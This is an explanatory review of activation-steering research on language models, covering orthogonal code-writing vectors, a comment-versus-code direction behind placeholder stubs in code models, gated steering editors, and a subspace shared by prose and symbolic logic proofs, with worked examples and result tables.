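*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes the method that produced the original vector, which needs no examples of code. The method adds a random vector of fixed length at an early layer, then repeatedly adjusts it to change the hidden states at a later layer as much as possible. Different starting points lead to different vectors. Many have little effect, but some produce a consistent behaviour, such as writing Python. Random vectors of the same length usually just reword the model's normal answer, so a vector with an unusually large effect for its length probably points in a direction that later layers use.

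Jacob G-W kept the idea of adjusting a vector but changed the goal. Let v be the original code vector, and let F(w) be the average layer-16 state over a prompt's tokens when a vector w is added at layer 8. The search for each new vector went as follows:

1. Start with a new w and measure how far F(w) is from F(v).
2. Adjust w slightly to reduce that distance.
3. Remove any part of w that lies along v or along a vector found earlier.
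4. Repeat until w is good enough, then add it to the list.

For example, if the list contains only a vector along (1, 0, 0), removing that direction from a candidate (3, 2, 1) leaves (0, 2, 1). Every vector on the final list is therefore orthogonal to all the others, so a 2,048-dimensional space can contain at most 2,048 of them.

The search produced 1,558 vectors before new ones began shrinking towards zero. Roughly the first 800 mostly made the model write code, usually Python and occasionally another language such as JavaScript. Failures then became more common, and after about vector 1,030 most of the outputs weren't code. Jacob G-W also compared the model's next-token probabilities under each vector with those under v, and found them very close until about vector 700. Both the 800 and the 700 are approximate, because the first comes from reading sampled answers and the second from one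 token position in one prompt.

The new vectors were also much longer than the original, at about 20 units compared with 7. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to 7 units, the model went back to its normal answer.

### How much one direction could explain

A model can have hundreds of orthogonal code vectors and still have a single code direction. Suppose a state consists of two numbers and the later layers respond only to their sum. The vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) are orthogonal, but adding either one has the same effect because each raises the sum by 2. Both lie partly along (1, 1), the direction the later layers respond to, and each has a cosine of 0.71 with it.

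There is a limit to how much orthogonal vectors can share in this way. Let d be the true code direction, with length 1, and let c₁, …, cₙ be its cosines with n orthogonal vectors. Each cosine is also the component of d along that vector. By Pythagoras, the squares of components in perpendicular directions add up to at most the squared length of d:

c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ² ≤ 1.

If every cosine is at least δ, the left side is at least nδ². So

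nδ² ≤ 1, which means δ ≤ 1/√n.

The limit is 0.71 for two vectors, which the toy example reaches. It falls to about 0.035 for 800 vectors, which corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees. So for any d, at least one of the 800 vectors must be at least that close to perpendicular to d.

A small cosine can still matter if the vector is long. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 to d moves the state 0.7 units along d. If that is enough to trigger code, the original vector, which has length 7, needs a cosine of only 0.1 to do the same. The single-direction explanation then predicts that a vector of length 0.7 pointing straight along d should also make the model write code, which is easy to test. If it does, it would be odd for a search for large effects at a fixed length to have produced the much less efficient original vector.

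The other prediction is that at least about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should produce code. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and d typically has a size of about 0.022, but about one time in 18 it exceeds 0.035, which should be enough at that length. Random vectors failed at the shorter original length, but this is consistent with the prediction because they would have needed a cosine of 0.1, which almost never occurs by chance.

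At a given state, any smooth measure of how likely the model is to write code has a single direction of steepest increase, and a very small push changes that measure only through its component along that direction. It is unclear whether the same direction works across prompts and for pushes large enough to change the output.

### Averages that failed until they were longer

Averaging the vectors gives more direct evidence. In the toy example, the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which still raises the sum by 2. If the code vectors worked only through a shared component, their average would keep that component and lose much of the rest, so it should work at least as well as any single code vector.

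The average of the first 20 vectors produced no code, and neither did the average of the first three. The average of the first two produced code only sometimes. A commenter on the post pointed out that averaging n orthogonal vectors of equal length divides the length by √n. The average of 20 vectors of length 20 therefore has a length of only about 4.5, and individual vectors had already failed to produce code at length 7. Jacob G-W then multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, and they produced code.

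A different toy rule fits all of this. Suppose the later layers respond to x² + y² rather than x + y:

| Vector added to (0, 0) | x + y | x² + y² |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| Their average, (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| The average restored to length 2, (1.41, 1.41) | 2.83 | 4 |
| Their difference at length 2, (1.41, −1.41) | 0 | 4 |

Under the x² + y² rule, a long enough push in any direction in the plane works. The real model is more complicated, but the failed averages suggest that its response depends on more than how far a push goes along one line. The success of the rescaled averages doesn't help decide whether this is so, because multiplying by √n also multiplies any shared component.

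The last row of the table suggests a better test, which is to subtract one code vector from another and rescale the difference to the original length. This should cancel most of any component the two vectors share, so if a single shared direction causes the code, the model should write little or none. If the model still wrote code, the case for many directions would be much stronger.

### Code tokens and the layers in between

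Another commenter suggested that each vector might represent one token that often appears in code, and that the model continues in code once it is steered to write that token. A vocabulary could easily contain 800 such tokens. The suggestion was partly meant to explain why averages failed, but that needs less explanation now that rescaled averages work. It is also hard to reconcile with the search, which trained every vector to reproduce the same layer-16 state rather than to find a different way of making the model write code.

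Jacob G-W considered two further possibilities. The first is that the model stores copies of a common property such as code in several directions, so that it can combine code with many other features without interference, though 800 copies seemed like too many. The second is that the vectors are artificial inputs that exploit the network and never occur when it runs normally, as their length suggests. One could test this by letting the model write code without steering and checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its hidden states.

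A third commenter found the result unsurprising, because layers 9 to 16 are nonlinear and can turn quite different inputs into nearly the same output. To check, the commenter asked the model how to feed the cat, added different code vectors at layer 8, and compared the layer-16 states. The states were very similar, except those from the last vectors on the list, which also produced code less reliably. States from random vectors were much less alike.

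The search had trained the vectors to match at layer 16, so some similarity was inevitable. The check shows that the match carries over to a new, unrelated question. The comparison with random vectors shows that these layers don't simply erase whatever is added at layer 8. But neither result explains how the code vectors converge, since vectors with a shared component would also end up close together.

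### Other properties with more than one vector

Different vectors can have similar effects in tasks other than writing code. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models learned what a codename stood for, such as "City 12345" for London. The obvious steering vector, the average state for "London" minus the state for the codename, worked well at early layers. Vectors learned by training also worked, but they had very low cosine similarity to the obvious one, and training again from a different random start gave noticeably different vectors. A code vector found by a search could likewise differ a lot from a difference-in-means vector for code, even if both make the model write Python.

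Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model's behaviour can never identify a unique steering vector. Adding a small steering vector v to the model's state changes its output scores by roughly Jv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each number in the state. If some nonzero vector n has Jn = 0, then v and v + n have roughly the same effect, and so do infinitely many other vectors.

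The algebra is right, but their experiments don't show that the model ignores the vectors they added. They took steering vectors for five traits, including formality and sentiment, and added a random perpendicular vector to each. Classifiers scored the resulting text almost the same. The original vector was still in the sum, so the text could stay equally formal while changing in other ways. The perpendicular vectors did change the next-token scores. For formality in Qwen2.5-3B, steering with v moved these scores by 43.7 units, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9.

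Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector moved the scores further, by 57.8. But replacing v removes its effect and adds the random vector's. If the two effects are roughly perpendicular, the expected distance is √(43.7² + 40.9²) = 59.9, so the added vectors were about as disruptive as random ones. The same calculation comes within 15% of the measured value for all five traits in both of their models. Jacob G-W's experiment is better evidence that there are several ways to make a model write code, because each new vector replaced the original instead of being added to it.

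### An average difference between text and code

In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) computed a difference-in-means vector for text and code. They ran Llama 2 7B Chat on 5,000 samples of each, averaged the last token's state in each set, and subtracted the code average from the text average. Adding this vector should make the model worse at code, with little effect on its text ability.

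They measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was right, on 500,000 tokens each of code and text. At the better layers, steering that cut accuracy on code by 10% cut accuracy on text by only 3%. Stronger steering at layer 15 cut accuracy by 40% on code and 20% on text. As a control, they shuffled the numbers within each vector, which keeps its length but changes its direction. The shuffled vectors were less selective and performed like the real vectors at the worse layers. At the first layer, the real vector hurt accuracy more on text than on code, the opposite of the intended effect.

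So the direction has some specific connection with code, but predicting the next token of an existing file is very different from solving a problem. The vector may also reflect format confounds such as length and source. Comparing comments and code from the same files would remove some of these.

### Steering from wordy prose to terse mathematics

No published study appears to have steered between matched code and prose solutions and measured accuracy, and the closest one uses mathematical notation instead of code. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) collected two solutions to each of 50 problems, the model's own wordy chain of thought and a short solution from GPT-4o, which they had told to use mathematics and as little English as possible. They averaged the difference between the final-token states and added the resulting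 vector at every token the model wrote.

They tested three reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the easier GSM8K. For comparison, the table also includes a prompt that asks for very short steps:

| Accuracy (%) / tokens | Unsteered | Prompt for short steps | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 88.8 / 3,984 | 88.2 / 1,852 | 89.0 / 1,543 |
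| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 88.6 / 1,080 | 87.9 / 550 | 88.6 / 536 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 89.2 / 3,554 | 88.8 / 3,028 | 89.2 / 2,353 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 89.1 / 2,610 | 89.1 / 914 | 89.3 / 850 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 93.8 / 4,508 | 93.8 / 3,400 | 94.2 / 2,222 |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 96.5 / 1,530 | 96.2 / 1,116 | 96.4 / 830 |

Steering shortened the solutions by 34% to 67% and kept accuracy about the same. The largest accuracy gain, 0.4 points on MATH-500, amounts to two problems. Many steering experiments reduce accuracy, and avoiding that here required moderate steering, since stronger steering made the solutions even shorter but less accurate. The prompt produced much of the same shortening on GSM8K, but less of it on MATH-500 for the two larger models.

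For the Qwen model, the vectors from MATH-500 and GSM8K had a cosine similarity of 0.92, and each worked nearly as well on the other dataset as on its own. But it is hard to say what these vectors represent. The wordy solutions were longer, came from a different model and often included rechecks of finished work. In one published pair, the wordy version adds three polynomials, then repeats all the additions. A vector that only discouraged rechecking would shorten the answers about as well as one that moved the model towards mathematical notation. The main results also include no random-direction control.

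*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reports a clearer gain in accuracy from steering in the opposite direction. A vector learned from a single arithmetic prompt made the small model Qwen-1.8B-Base write out a chain of thought, and its accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11% to 63%. The result shows that adding one fixed vector can improve a model's answers by changing how it works them out, here by making it write steps it would otherwise have skipped. A prompt asking for steps might have done as well, and a model that already reasons at length has less to gain.

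## A direction that separates comments from code

At each new statement, a model completing a Python file can write either code or a comment that explains it in prose. In *Solution or Skeleton?*, Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026) found a direction that separates comments from code in several code models, pushed hidden states along it and tested the resulting programs. Their comments and code come from the same kind of file, which removes some of the format confounds that arise from comparing an average over code with an average over unrelated text.

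Most of the comments Zhang and colleagues studied are placeholders, such as "# Your code here". A code model often receives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and has to write the rest. The same text appears in programming exercises, followed by a placeholder for the student to fill in, and models sometimes write the placeholder too. Zhang and colleagues call this deferral, and count a function as deferred if it opens with a placeholder comment or with a stub, such as `pass`, which does nothing, or `raise NotImplementedError`, which stops the program.

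They mainly used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks with tests, and let each model continue the text without chat formatting. Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters (Coder-1.5B) began 34.8% of the functions with a placeholder, while the version with 7 billion parameters (Coder-7B) did so for 9.1%.

### How the rest of the file affects the choice

In this invented file, the model has to continue after the last line:

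```python
# homework/hw3_starter.py

def count_vowels(text):
    """Return the number of vowels in text."""
    # Your code here
    pass

def largest(numbers):
    """Return the largest number in the list."""
```

The path in the first line and the unfinished function both suggest an exercise. Zhang and colleagues tested the two cues separately:

| Text above the task | Median deferral over 23 models (%) |
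|---|---|
| Finished function | 3.0 |
| Function with "# Your code here" and `pass` | 98.4 |
| Function with `raise NotImplementedError` | 97.0 |
| Header from a file of reference solutions | 18.2 |
| Neutral header | 16.8 |
| Header from an exercise | 61.8 |

In a comparison of 21 models, an unfinished neighbouring function raised the deferral rate by a median of 95.7 percentage points compared with a finished one, and by at least 50 points in every model. Seed-Coder-8B never deferred under the plain prompt, but deferred on 98.2% of tasks after an unfinished neighbour. The models were copying the neighbour's stub, and hardly ever substituted a different one. If the neighbour raised an error, the new function nearly always did too.

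Exercise-style headers raised deferral over reference-style ones in all 23 comparable models, even though a header contains no stub to copy. Some of the headers included an instruction to fill in the functions, which models could have been following, but changing one word in a path, from `solution.py` to `starter.py`, was enough to raise deferral by a median of 16.6 points.

Unfinished functions tend to occur together in real files, and the models have learned this pattern. In a sample of 10,000 Python files from GitHub, 12.6% of documented functions were unfinished if the file contained another unfinished one, compared with 0.4% otherwise. When the models continued real files after an unfinished function, the median model deferred or left the body empty 34.5% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the original programmers. The match may be this close partly because the models had probably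 seen many of the files in training. Following the pattern also causes mistakes. When the real function contained code, an unfinished function above it raised the deferral rate from 0.5% to 7.1%.

### Reading the choice layer by layer

To find where in the network the choice appears, Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens, the technique that turned up English words in Llama-2's processing of Python. It applies the model's final scoring step early, to the state h at layer ℓ:

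scores at layer ℓ = W · norm(h at layer ℓ),

where the matrix W holds one output vector per token and norm is the rescaling that comes before the model's final step.

Suppose a model has only two tokens, `return` with output vector (1, 0) and `#` with output vector (0, 1). Without rescaling, a middle-layer state of (3, 1) gives `return` a score of 3 and `#` a score of 1, which convert to probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the later layers add (0, 4), the state becomes (3, 5) and the probabilities swap.

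Coder-1.5B similarly shifts from code tokens to comment tokens when it is about to write a placeholder. At layer 18, tokens that open a comment had a combined probability of 0.03 in the logit lens, compared with 0.54 for tokens that begin an implementation. The two probabilities were equal at layer 20, and the probability of the comment tokens then peaked at 0.77. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) lists 28 layers for this model, so the switch comes in the last third. Coder-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Qwen3-8B-Instruct had the same late rise in comment tokens.

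The late rise doesn't prove that the models choose late. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the logit lens assumes a middle-layer state is already in the format that the final step expects, so it would miss a choice in another format. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method works poorly for some model families, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM. Even when the lens can read a token, later layers may not use it.

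### Swapping states between two files

Activation patching tests what a state does by copying it into another run of the model. In *PatchLens*, a paper about a teaching tool, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which their model completes with "Rome". They ran the model on a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower and copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" into the same layer of the Colosseum run. The model then answered "Paris". The logit lens alone would have suggested "France", its top token for that state, with "Paris" third.

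Zhang and colleagues patched between two versions of the same programming task:

1. They ran the model with a finished neighbour and saved its states at the end of the prompt and along the first line of the answer.
2. They ran it with an unfinished neighbour, but replaced the states at one layer with the saved ones.
3. They measured how much likelier the correct first line of code became relative to "# Your code here".
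4. They repeated this for every layer, and then did the same with reference and exercise headers.

The measure is the share of the gap between the two versions that the patch closes:

effect = (patched − unfinished) / (finished − unfinished).

Each term is an average log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more likely the code line is than the placeholder. For Coder-1.5B, the full gap between neighbours was 7.83, so a finished neighbour typically multiplied the odds in favour of code by about 2,500 (e^7.83). A patch with an effect of 0.5 covers half the gap, which multiplies the odds by about 50.

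Patching the last layer has to close the whole gap, because the next token depends on nothing else. The informative part is how early the effect appears:

| Layer | Coder-1.5B | Coder-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch closes 50% of the header gap | 15 | 17 | 12 |
| Patch closes 90% of the header gap | 17 | 19 | 21 |
| Patch closes 50% of the neighbour gap | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| Patch closes 90% of the neighbour gap | 23 | 22 | 22 |
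| Comment tokens start to surge in the logit lens | 19 | 23 | 22 |

In all three models, the states carried at least 90% of the header's influence before the comment tokens surged. The late layers therefore seem to turn an earlier classification of the file into a token, at least for headers.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that restoring a behaviour by patching in a state shows that the state is sufficient for the behaviour, but not that the model needs it. Patching also reveals only what differs between the two prompts.

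In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to the header or the neighbour in half of the layers at a time. Blocking the first half removed 77% to 87% of the header's effect, depending on the model, and blocking the second half removed 55% to 92% of the neighbour's. The two cues thus produce the same output by partly different routes. Steering along a direction for placeholders more than closed the header gap, but closed at most 23% of the neighbour gap in any model. A vector that works against one cause of a behaviour can therefore have little effect on another, even when the model writes the same line in both cases.

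### Adding the direction

The steering vector d is the average state before a comment minus the average state before code. In late layers, a linear probe separates the two kinds of state with an AUC of about 0.99. This is unsurprising so close to the output, where the state before a comment must already lead to a higher score for `#` than for the alternatives.

Applying the final scoring step to d also gives mostly the expected words. Of the 50 highest-scoring tokens, 13 in Coder-1.5B and 18 in Coder-7B open a comment, compared with about 4 by chance.

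Zhang and colleagues then added d where the models would otherwise have begun with code:

| | Coder-1.5B | Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that began with code | 98 | 131 |
| Switched after adding d | 26 (27%) | 68 (52%) |
| Switched after adding a matched random direction | 20 (20%) | 4 (3%) |
| Change in accuracy from adding d, in points | −9.8 | −19.5 |

The result for Coder-7B is strong. For Coder-1.5B, the difference between d and a random direction is six functions, which could easily be chance. The 26 switches would have looked like good evidence without the random-direction control.

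Random vectors may well have succeeded in Coder-1.5B because the model was already close to deferring on many tasks, as its 34.8% placeholder rate suggests, and almost any disturbance could make it defer. If so, random vectors should also turn some of its placeholders into code. They probably didn't succeed by pointing towards d, since nearly all of them are close to perpendicular to it.

The direction d seems to push a model towards comments in general, not just those that defer work, and the content of the comments seems to depend on what the model usually writes. In Qwen3-8B-Instruct, adding d produced 29 explanatory comments and only 4 placeholders, with no change in accuracy. Stubs such as `pass` also defer work, but they fall on the code side of d because they are code.

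### Steering only when a comment is coming

Subtracting d makes the model less likely to write comments. A simpler method is to ban the tokens that open comments, which raised accuracy on Coder-1.5B by about 8 points. Most of the gain came from tasks where the model would otherwise have started with a placeholder.

A ban also removes comments that help. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave four weaker models comments that stronger models had written for the same problem. When the comments described a correct solution, the weaker models' accuracy rose by 17.2 points on average. One wrong step in the description removed the gain. Banning comments in Qwen3-8B-Instruct fixed 13 HumanEval tasks and broke 13 others.

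Subtracting d from every state would have a similar drawback, since it would also disturb the model where no placeholder was coming. Gated steering limits the edit to certain states. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write the general form as

h' = h + α g(h) v,

where the gate g(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current state. In Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues' *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), a linear probe supplies g, so that states which look only slightly undesirable get a weak push.

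At the start of each statement, a probe in Zhang and colleagues' probe-gated editor estimates the probability p that the model is about to write a comment. If p is at least 0.5, the editor replaces h with h − αd. Otherwise it leaves h unchanged. In the two-token example, with d = (0, 4) and α = 1, the editor would change the state (3, 5), where `#` has a probability of 88%, back to (3, 1). It would leave a state already at (3, 1) unchanged, whereas ungated steering would move it to (3, −3).

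The SymBench results suggested that a steering method needs a rule for when to steer, and the probe provides one. But it only predicts whether a comment is coming and can't tell whether that comment would do harm.

### How much the edits helped

The paper's two headline gains over a comment ban are 8.5 points for the instruction-tuned version of Coder-1.5B and 5.5 points for Qwen3-8B-Instruct. Neither comes from the probe-gated editor. The first belongs to "whitespace-gated" steering, a term the paper doesn't define but which suggests edits at the whitespace where a statement begins. The second comes from what the paper calls latent steering, at layer 35. Probe gating led the ban by 6.7 and 4.3 points in the same two settings. These are the changes from each model's unedited accuracy on HumanEval:

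| Model | Unedited (%) | Probe-gated | Whitespace-gated | Comment ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 45.7 | +17.7 | +19.5 | +11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 68.3 | +4.3 | +5.5 | 0.0 |
| Coder-1.5B | 42.1 | +5.5 | +6.1 | +7.9 |
| Coder-7B | 59.8 | +1.8 | +2.4 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 29.3 | +2.4 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 26.2 | +1.8 | −0.6 | +1.2 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 78.7 | −1.8 | −2.4 | −2.4 |

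Whitespace-gated steering produced its largest gain on the instruction-tuned Coder-1.5B, raising its score by 19.5 points, from 45.7% to 65.2%, but a good part of that gain may come from repairing a problem with this particular setup. The unedited model scored 59.1% in another of the paper's experiments on the same benchmark, and banning placeholders alone raised that score to 64.6%. Zhang and colleagues warn that scores depend on the software that runs the test, but for most of the other models the two experiments' unedited scores differed by three points or less.

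The narrower ban is also a fairer comparison for steering than a ban on all comments. In the instruction-tuned Coder-1.5B, it fixed nine tasks and broke none. The evidence for steering is stronger in Qwen3-8B-Instruct, where the narrower ban fixed nothing and broke two tasks, but steering's 5.5-point improvement over the unedited model is not statistically significant (p = 0.093).

The two headline comparisons with the full ban have p-values of 0.024 and 0.012. Zhang and colleagues tried seven models and several kinds of edit, and chose some settings after seeing how a range of them performed. Correcting for the seven models alone would require a p-value below about 0.007.

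On 148 harder tasks from BigCodeBench, probe gating changed accuracy by −2 to +2 points, or at most three tasks in either direction. Whitespace gating changed it by −5.4 to +4.7 points. None of these changes was statistically significant.

A different gate did better on files that resemble exercises. It uses the state at the end of the prompt to detect such files and turns the editor on only for them. Combined with a ban on deferring in the first token, it added 7.9 points for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B after a neighbour containing only `...`, and 10.4 points for Coder-7B under an exercise header. For the other exercise-like files they tried, Zhang and colleagues found no reliable gain over the ban.

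### Choosing what to write next

The direction d seems to control what the model writes next more than how it reasons. It is easiest to read in the last third of the layers, where features tend to promote particular output tokens. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found this tendency in two Gemma 2 models, using features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a hidden state into many simpler parts.

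When the models did not write code in these experiments, they usually gave no solution. On one HumanEval task, Coder-1.5B wrote "# Your code here" and `pass`. With placeholders banned, it wrote a correct two-line solution. The ban did not tell the model how to solve the task, so it must already have been able to. Most deferred tasks were harder. Coder-1.5B deferred 59 tasks under the plain prompt, and when a finished neighbour led it to write code, it solved only 10 of them at least half the time.

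The choice can still affect much more than one token. Zhang and colleagues wrote the first line of each function for Coder-1.5B and let it continue. Starting with the first line of a correct solution raised accuracy by 25.6 points. When they put the same line in a comment beginning "# Verified approach:", accuracy fell by 12.8 points, and in 81 of the 164 tasks the model kept writing comments and never produced code. But a comment with one English sentence describing the right algorithm raised accuracy by 9.1 points. A comment can therefore keep the model writing comments or help it write better code, and d doesn't distinguish between the two.

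In ordinary chat, where three instruction-tuned models could answer freely, none deferred on any task, even with an unfinished function above it. In at least 90% of those answers, they also completed the unfinished function. When the researchers began the answer with the code prompt, so that the model was again continuing a file, an unfinished function above the task raised deferral to 37% in Coder-1.5B, 32% in Coder-7B and 4% in Qwen3-8B.

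The behaviour therefore depends on the model treating the prompt as a document to continue. Models without chat training also do this with prose. In an example from *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), Gemma-3-12B Base was given a request for a creative solution to a student's problem and continued it with "There will be partial credit for good ideas", as if it were writing the rest of an exam paper.

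Someone who asks a chat model to solve a logic puzzle would thus have no placeholder for the editor to remove. Code editors, by contrast, ask a model to fill a gap in an existing file. In that setting, an unfinished function below the gap raised deferral in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder from 8.5% to about 98%.

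## A subspace shared by verbal and symbolic proofs

The direction between comments and code came from a subtraction, so it represents what differs between the two. In *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, Fang, Thai and Lei looked instead for what proofs in English and in logical symbols have in common. Both can express the same reasoning, so the shared part of their hidden states might represent that reasoning. The theory of code as tidier prose also assumed a shared core, but Fang and colleagues tried to find one inside the model. They amplified the shared part while models reasoned in ordinary prose, and accuracy on logic problems rose.

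### Finding what two proofs have in common

In one of the paper's examples, a prose proof starts from the facts that Mip is a flurp and all flurps are red, and eventually concludes that Mip is warm. The symbolic proof takes the same steps in the same order, with lines such as `flurp(Mip)` and `red(Mip)`. The invented words stop a model from relying on what it knows about the world. The method has four steps:

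1. Run the model on both versions of each problem and average the hidden states over the tokens of each proof. At each layer, this gives one vector for the prose and one for the symbols.
2. Compress the two sets of vectors separately with principal component analysis, keeping enough components to explain 98% of the variance. *SVCCA* (2017) introduced this kind of compression before comparing layers of neural networks, because directions with little variance are mostly noise.
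3. Use canonical correlation analysis to find 32 pairs of directions, each with one direction for prose and one for symbols.
4. Convert the 32 prose directions back to the size of the full hidden state and make them perpendicular to each other. The space they span is the "logical subspace".

Canonical correlation analysis, which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, looks for measurements of two things that rise and fall together. If x is a prose vector and y is the symbolic vector for the same problem, it chooses weights a and b that maximise

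correlation(aᵀx, bᵀy)

across all the problems. Each further pair of weights does the same, but its scores must be uncorrelated with those of the earlier pairs.

Suppose three problems produce these states:

| Problem | Prose | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 10) |
| B | (2, 0) | (2, 10) |
| C | (3, 0) | (3, 10) |

The average for symbols minus the average for prose is (0, 10), so a code-text axis computed by this subtraction would be the second axis, which contains only the difference in form. Canonical correlation analysis first subtracts each column's own average, which removes this difference. The first position in both columns is then −1, 0 and 1, a perfect correlation, so the method picks the first axis.

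Subtracting the averages also removes anything that is the same in every proof. If applying a rule to a fact always added 5 to the first number, the analysis would give the same result as if nothing had been added. The method is therefore better suited to finding what distinguishes one proof from another, such as who it is about, than to finding a general process of deduction.

With too few examples, the method can also find strong correlations in noise. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* reports that correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between brain scans and symptoms fell to about zero on new data. Fang and colleagues had roughly 950 to 1,500 pairs of texts per benchmark. They measured how well prose and symbols aligned at each layer on 500 problems they had not used to find the directions.

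### Amplifying the shared part

Let P be the projection onto the subspace, which keeps the part of a state that lies inside it and removes the rest. The steering formula is

h' = h + λ‖h‖ · Ph / ‖Ph‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and λ sets the strength. If h = (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, then Ph = (3, 0) and ‖h‖ = 5. With λ = 0.1, the formula adds 0.5 along the first axis and gives (3.5, 4).

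This formula exaggerates whatever position a state already has in the subspace, even if that position reflects a mistake. For example, it moves (−3, 4) to (−3.5, 4). A fixed steering vector would push every state the same way. The size of the formula's push depends on the length of the whole state, so (0.3, 4), which is barely in the subspace, moves to about (0.7, 4), more than doubling its first number.

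Fang and colleagues applied the edit at one layer to every token of the generated reasoning. For each model and benchmark, they chose one of eight layers and one of seven strengths by measuring accuracy on separate development problems.

### Results on logic problems

The tests used five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters: three versions of Llama, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3-mini. FOLIO asks whether a hypothesis follows from a short set of premises, and PrOntoQA requires five-step deductions about invented creatures. ProofWriter has a closed-world version, in which anything not stated or derivable is false, and an open-world version, in which it may be unknown. These are averages over the five models:

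| Accuracy (%) | FOLIO | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter, closed | ProofWriter, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 53.3 | 63.2 | 56.7 | 50.6 |
| Steered chain of thought | 58.4 | 68.9 | 59.8 | 53.9 |
| Vote over three sampled answers | 56.9 | 68.8 | 57.2 | 53.6 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 58.0 | 66.3 | 64.6 | 60.8 |

Steering beat plain chain of thought in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.6 to 11.0 points. Such consistent gains are hard to explain by luck, because the steering settings were chosen on separate development problems. The size of each gain is less certain. Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 51.7% to 61.1% on FOLIO amounts to 19 more correct answers out of 203, and only 50 development problems were used to choose among as many as 56 settings.

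Three worked examples in the prompt did better than steering in 11 of the 20 combinations and tied in one. With Llama-3.1-8B on closed-world ProofWriter, accuracy was 66.4% with the examples and 55.6% with steering. Using examples also doesn't require access to hidden states or a large collection of paired proofs. Combining the two methods isn't necessarily better than using the stronger one alone. On PrOntoQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.4% with the examples, 75.4% with steering and 74.6% with both.

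Fang and colleagues compared their subspace with random directions for Llama-3.1-8B on PrOntoQA. The random directions gave no consistent gain and often lowered accuracy, while a negative λ in the learned subspace lowered it sharply. This suggests that the learned directions matter, at least in this model, but it doesn't show that the symbolic proofs were needed to find them. A stricter control would pair each prose proof with the symbolic proof of a different problem, or use the main directions of variation in the prose proofs alone. If either worked as well, the gain would not depend on what the prose and symbolic proofs of a problem share.

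The number of directions also affected accuracy. With the same layer and strength, accuracy was 73.0% with 16 directions and 71.0% with 64, barely above the unsteered 70.6%. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, a newer model trained for reasoning, every strength that Fang and colleagues tried improved accuracy, and the best raised it from 87.2% to 93.2% on PrOntoQA.

### What the subspace seems to contain

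To see which words the subspace responds to, Fang and colleagues measured projection energy, the share of a state's squared length that lies inside the subspace:

E(h) = ‖Ph‖² / ‖h‖².

For (3, 4) this is 9/25, or 0.36, and the steered state (3.5, 4) has an energy of 0.43.

Names and concepts, such as "Mip" and "flurp", had the highest energy. Negations and words like "every" had less, although some directions responded mainly to them. This pattern is expected from a method that looks for differences between problems. The names also appear in both proofs, so the shared part isn't independent of wording.

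Repeated names may also explain why the two kinds of proof were strongly aligned in early layers. Alignment dropped in the middle layers and recovered in the upper ones. The semantic hub hypothesis would instead suggest the most alignment in the middle layers.

FOLIO has no proofs to pair, so Fang and colleagues paired the English and logic versions of each problem's premises and hypothesis. They ended both versions with the same English sentence giving the correct answer. The subspace for FOLIO could therefore include a direction for "true" or "false". This pairing doesn't leak answers from the test problems, but amplifying such a direction could raise the probability of the answer the model was already most likely to give.

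Changes in the models' explanations suggest that a greater readiness to commit to an answer may be part of steering's effect on PrOntoQA too. On questions that the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B answered wrongly, steering shortened its explanation by about ten steps on average. In one case, the unsteered model kept repeating that it could not conclude anything, while the steered model stated the deduction and stopped. Any answer unfinished after 1,024 tokens counted as wrong, so breaking such loops could raise accuracy without improving the model's logic. The steered model also used "so" and "since" more often and "know" less often.

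Projection energy only weakly predicted whether an explanation led to the right answer. At the best layer, its AUC was about 0.65, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

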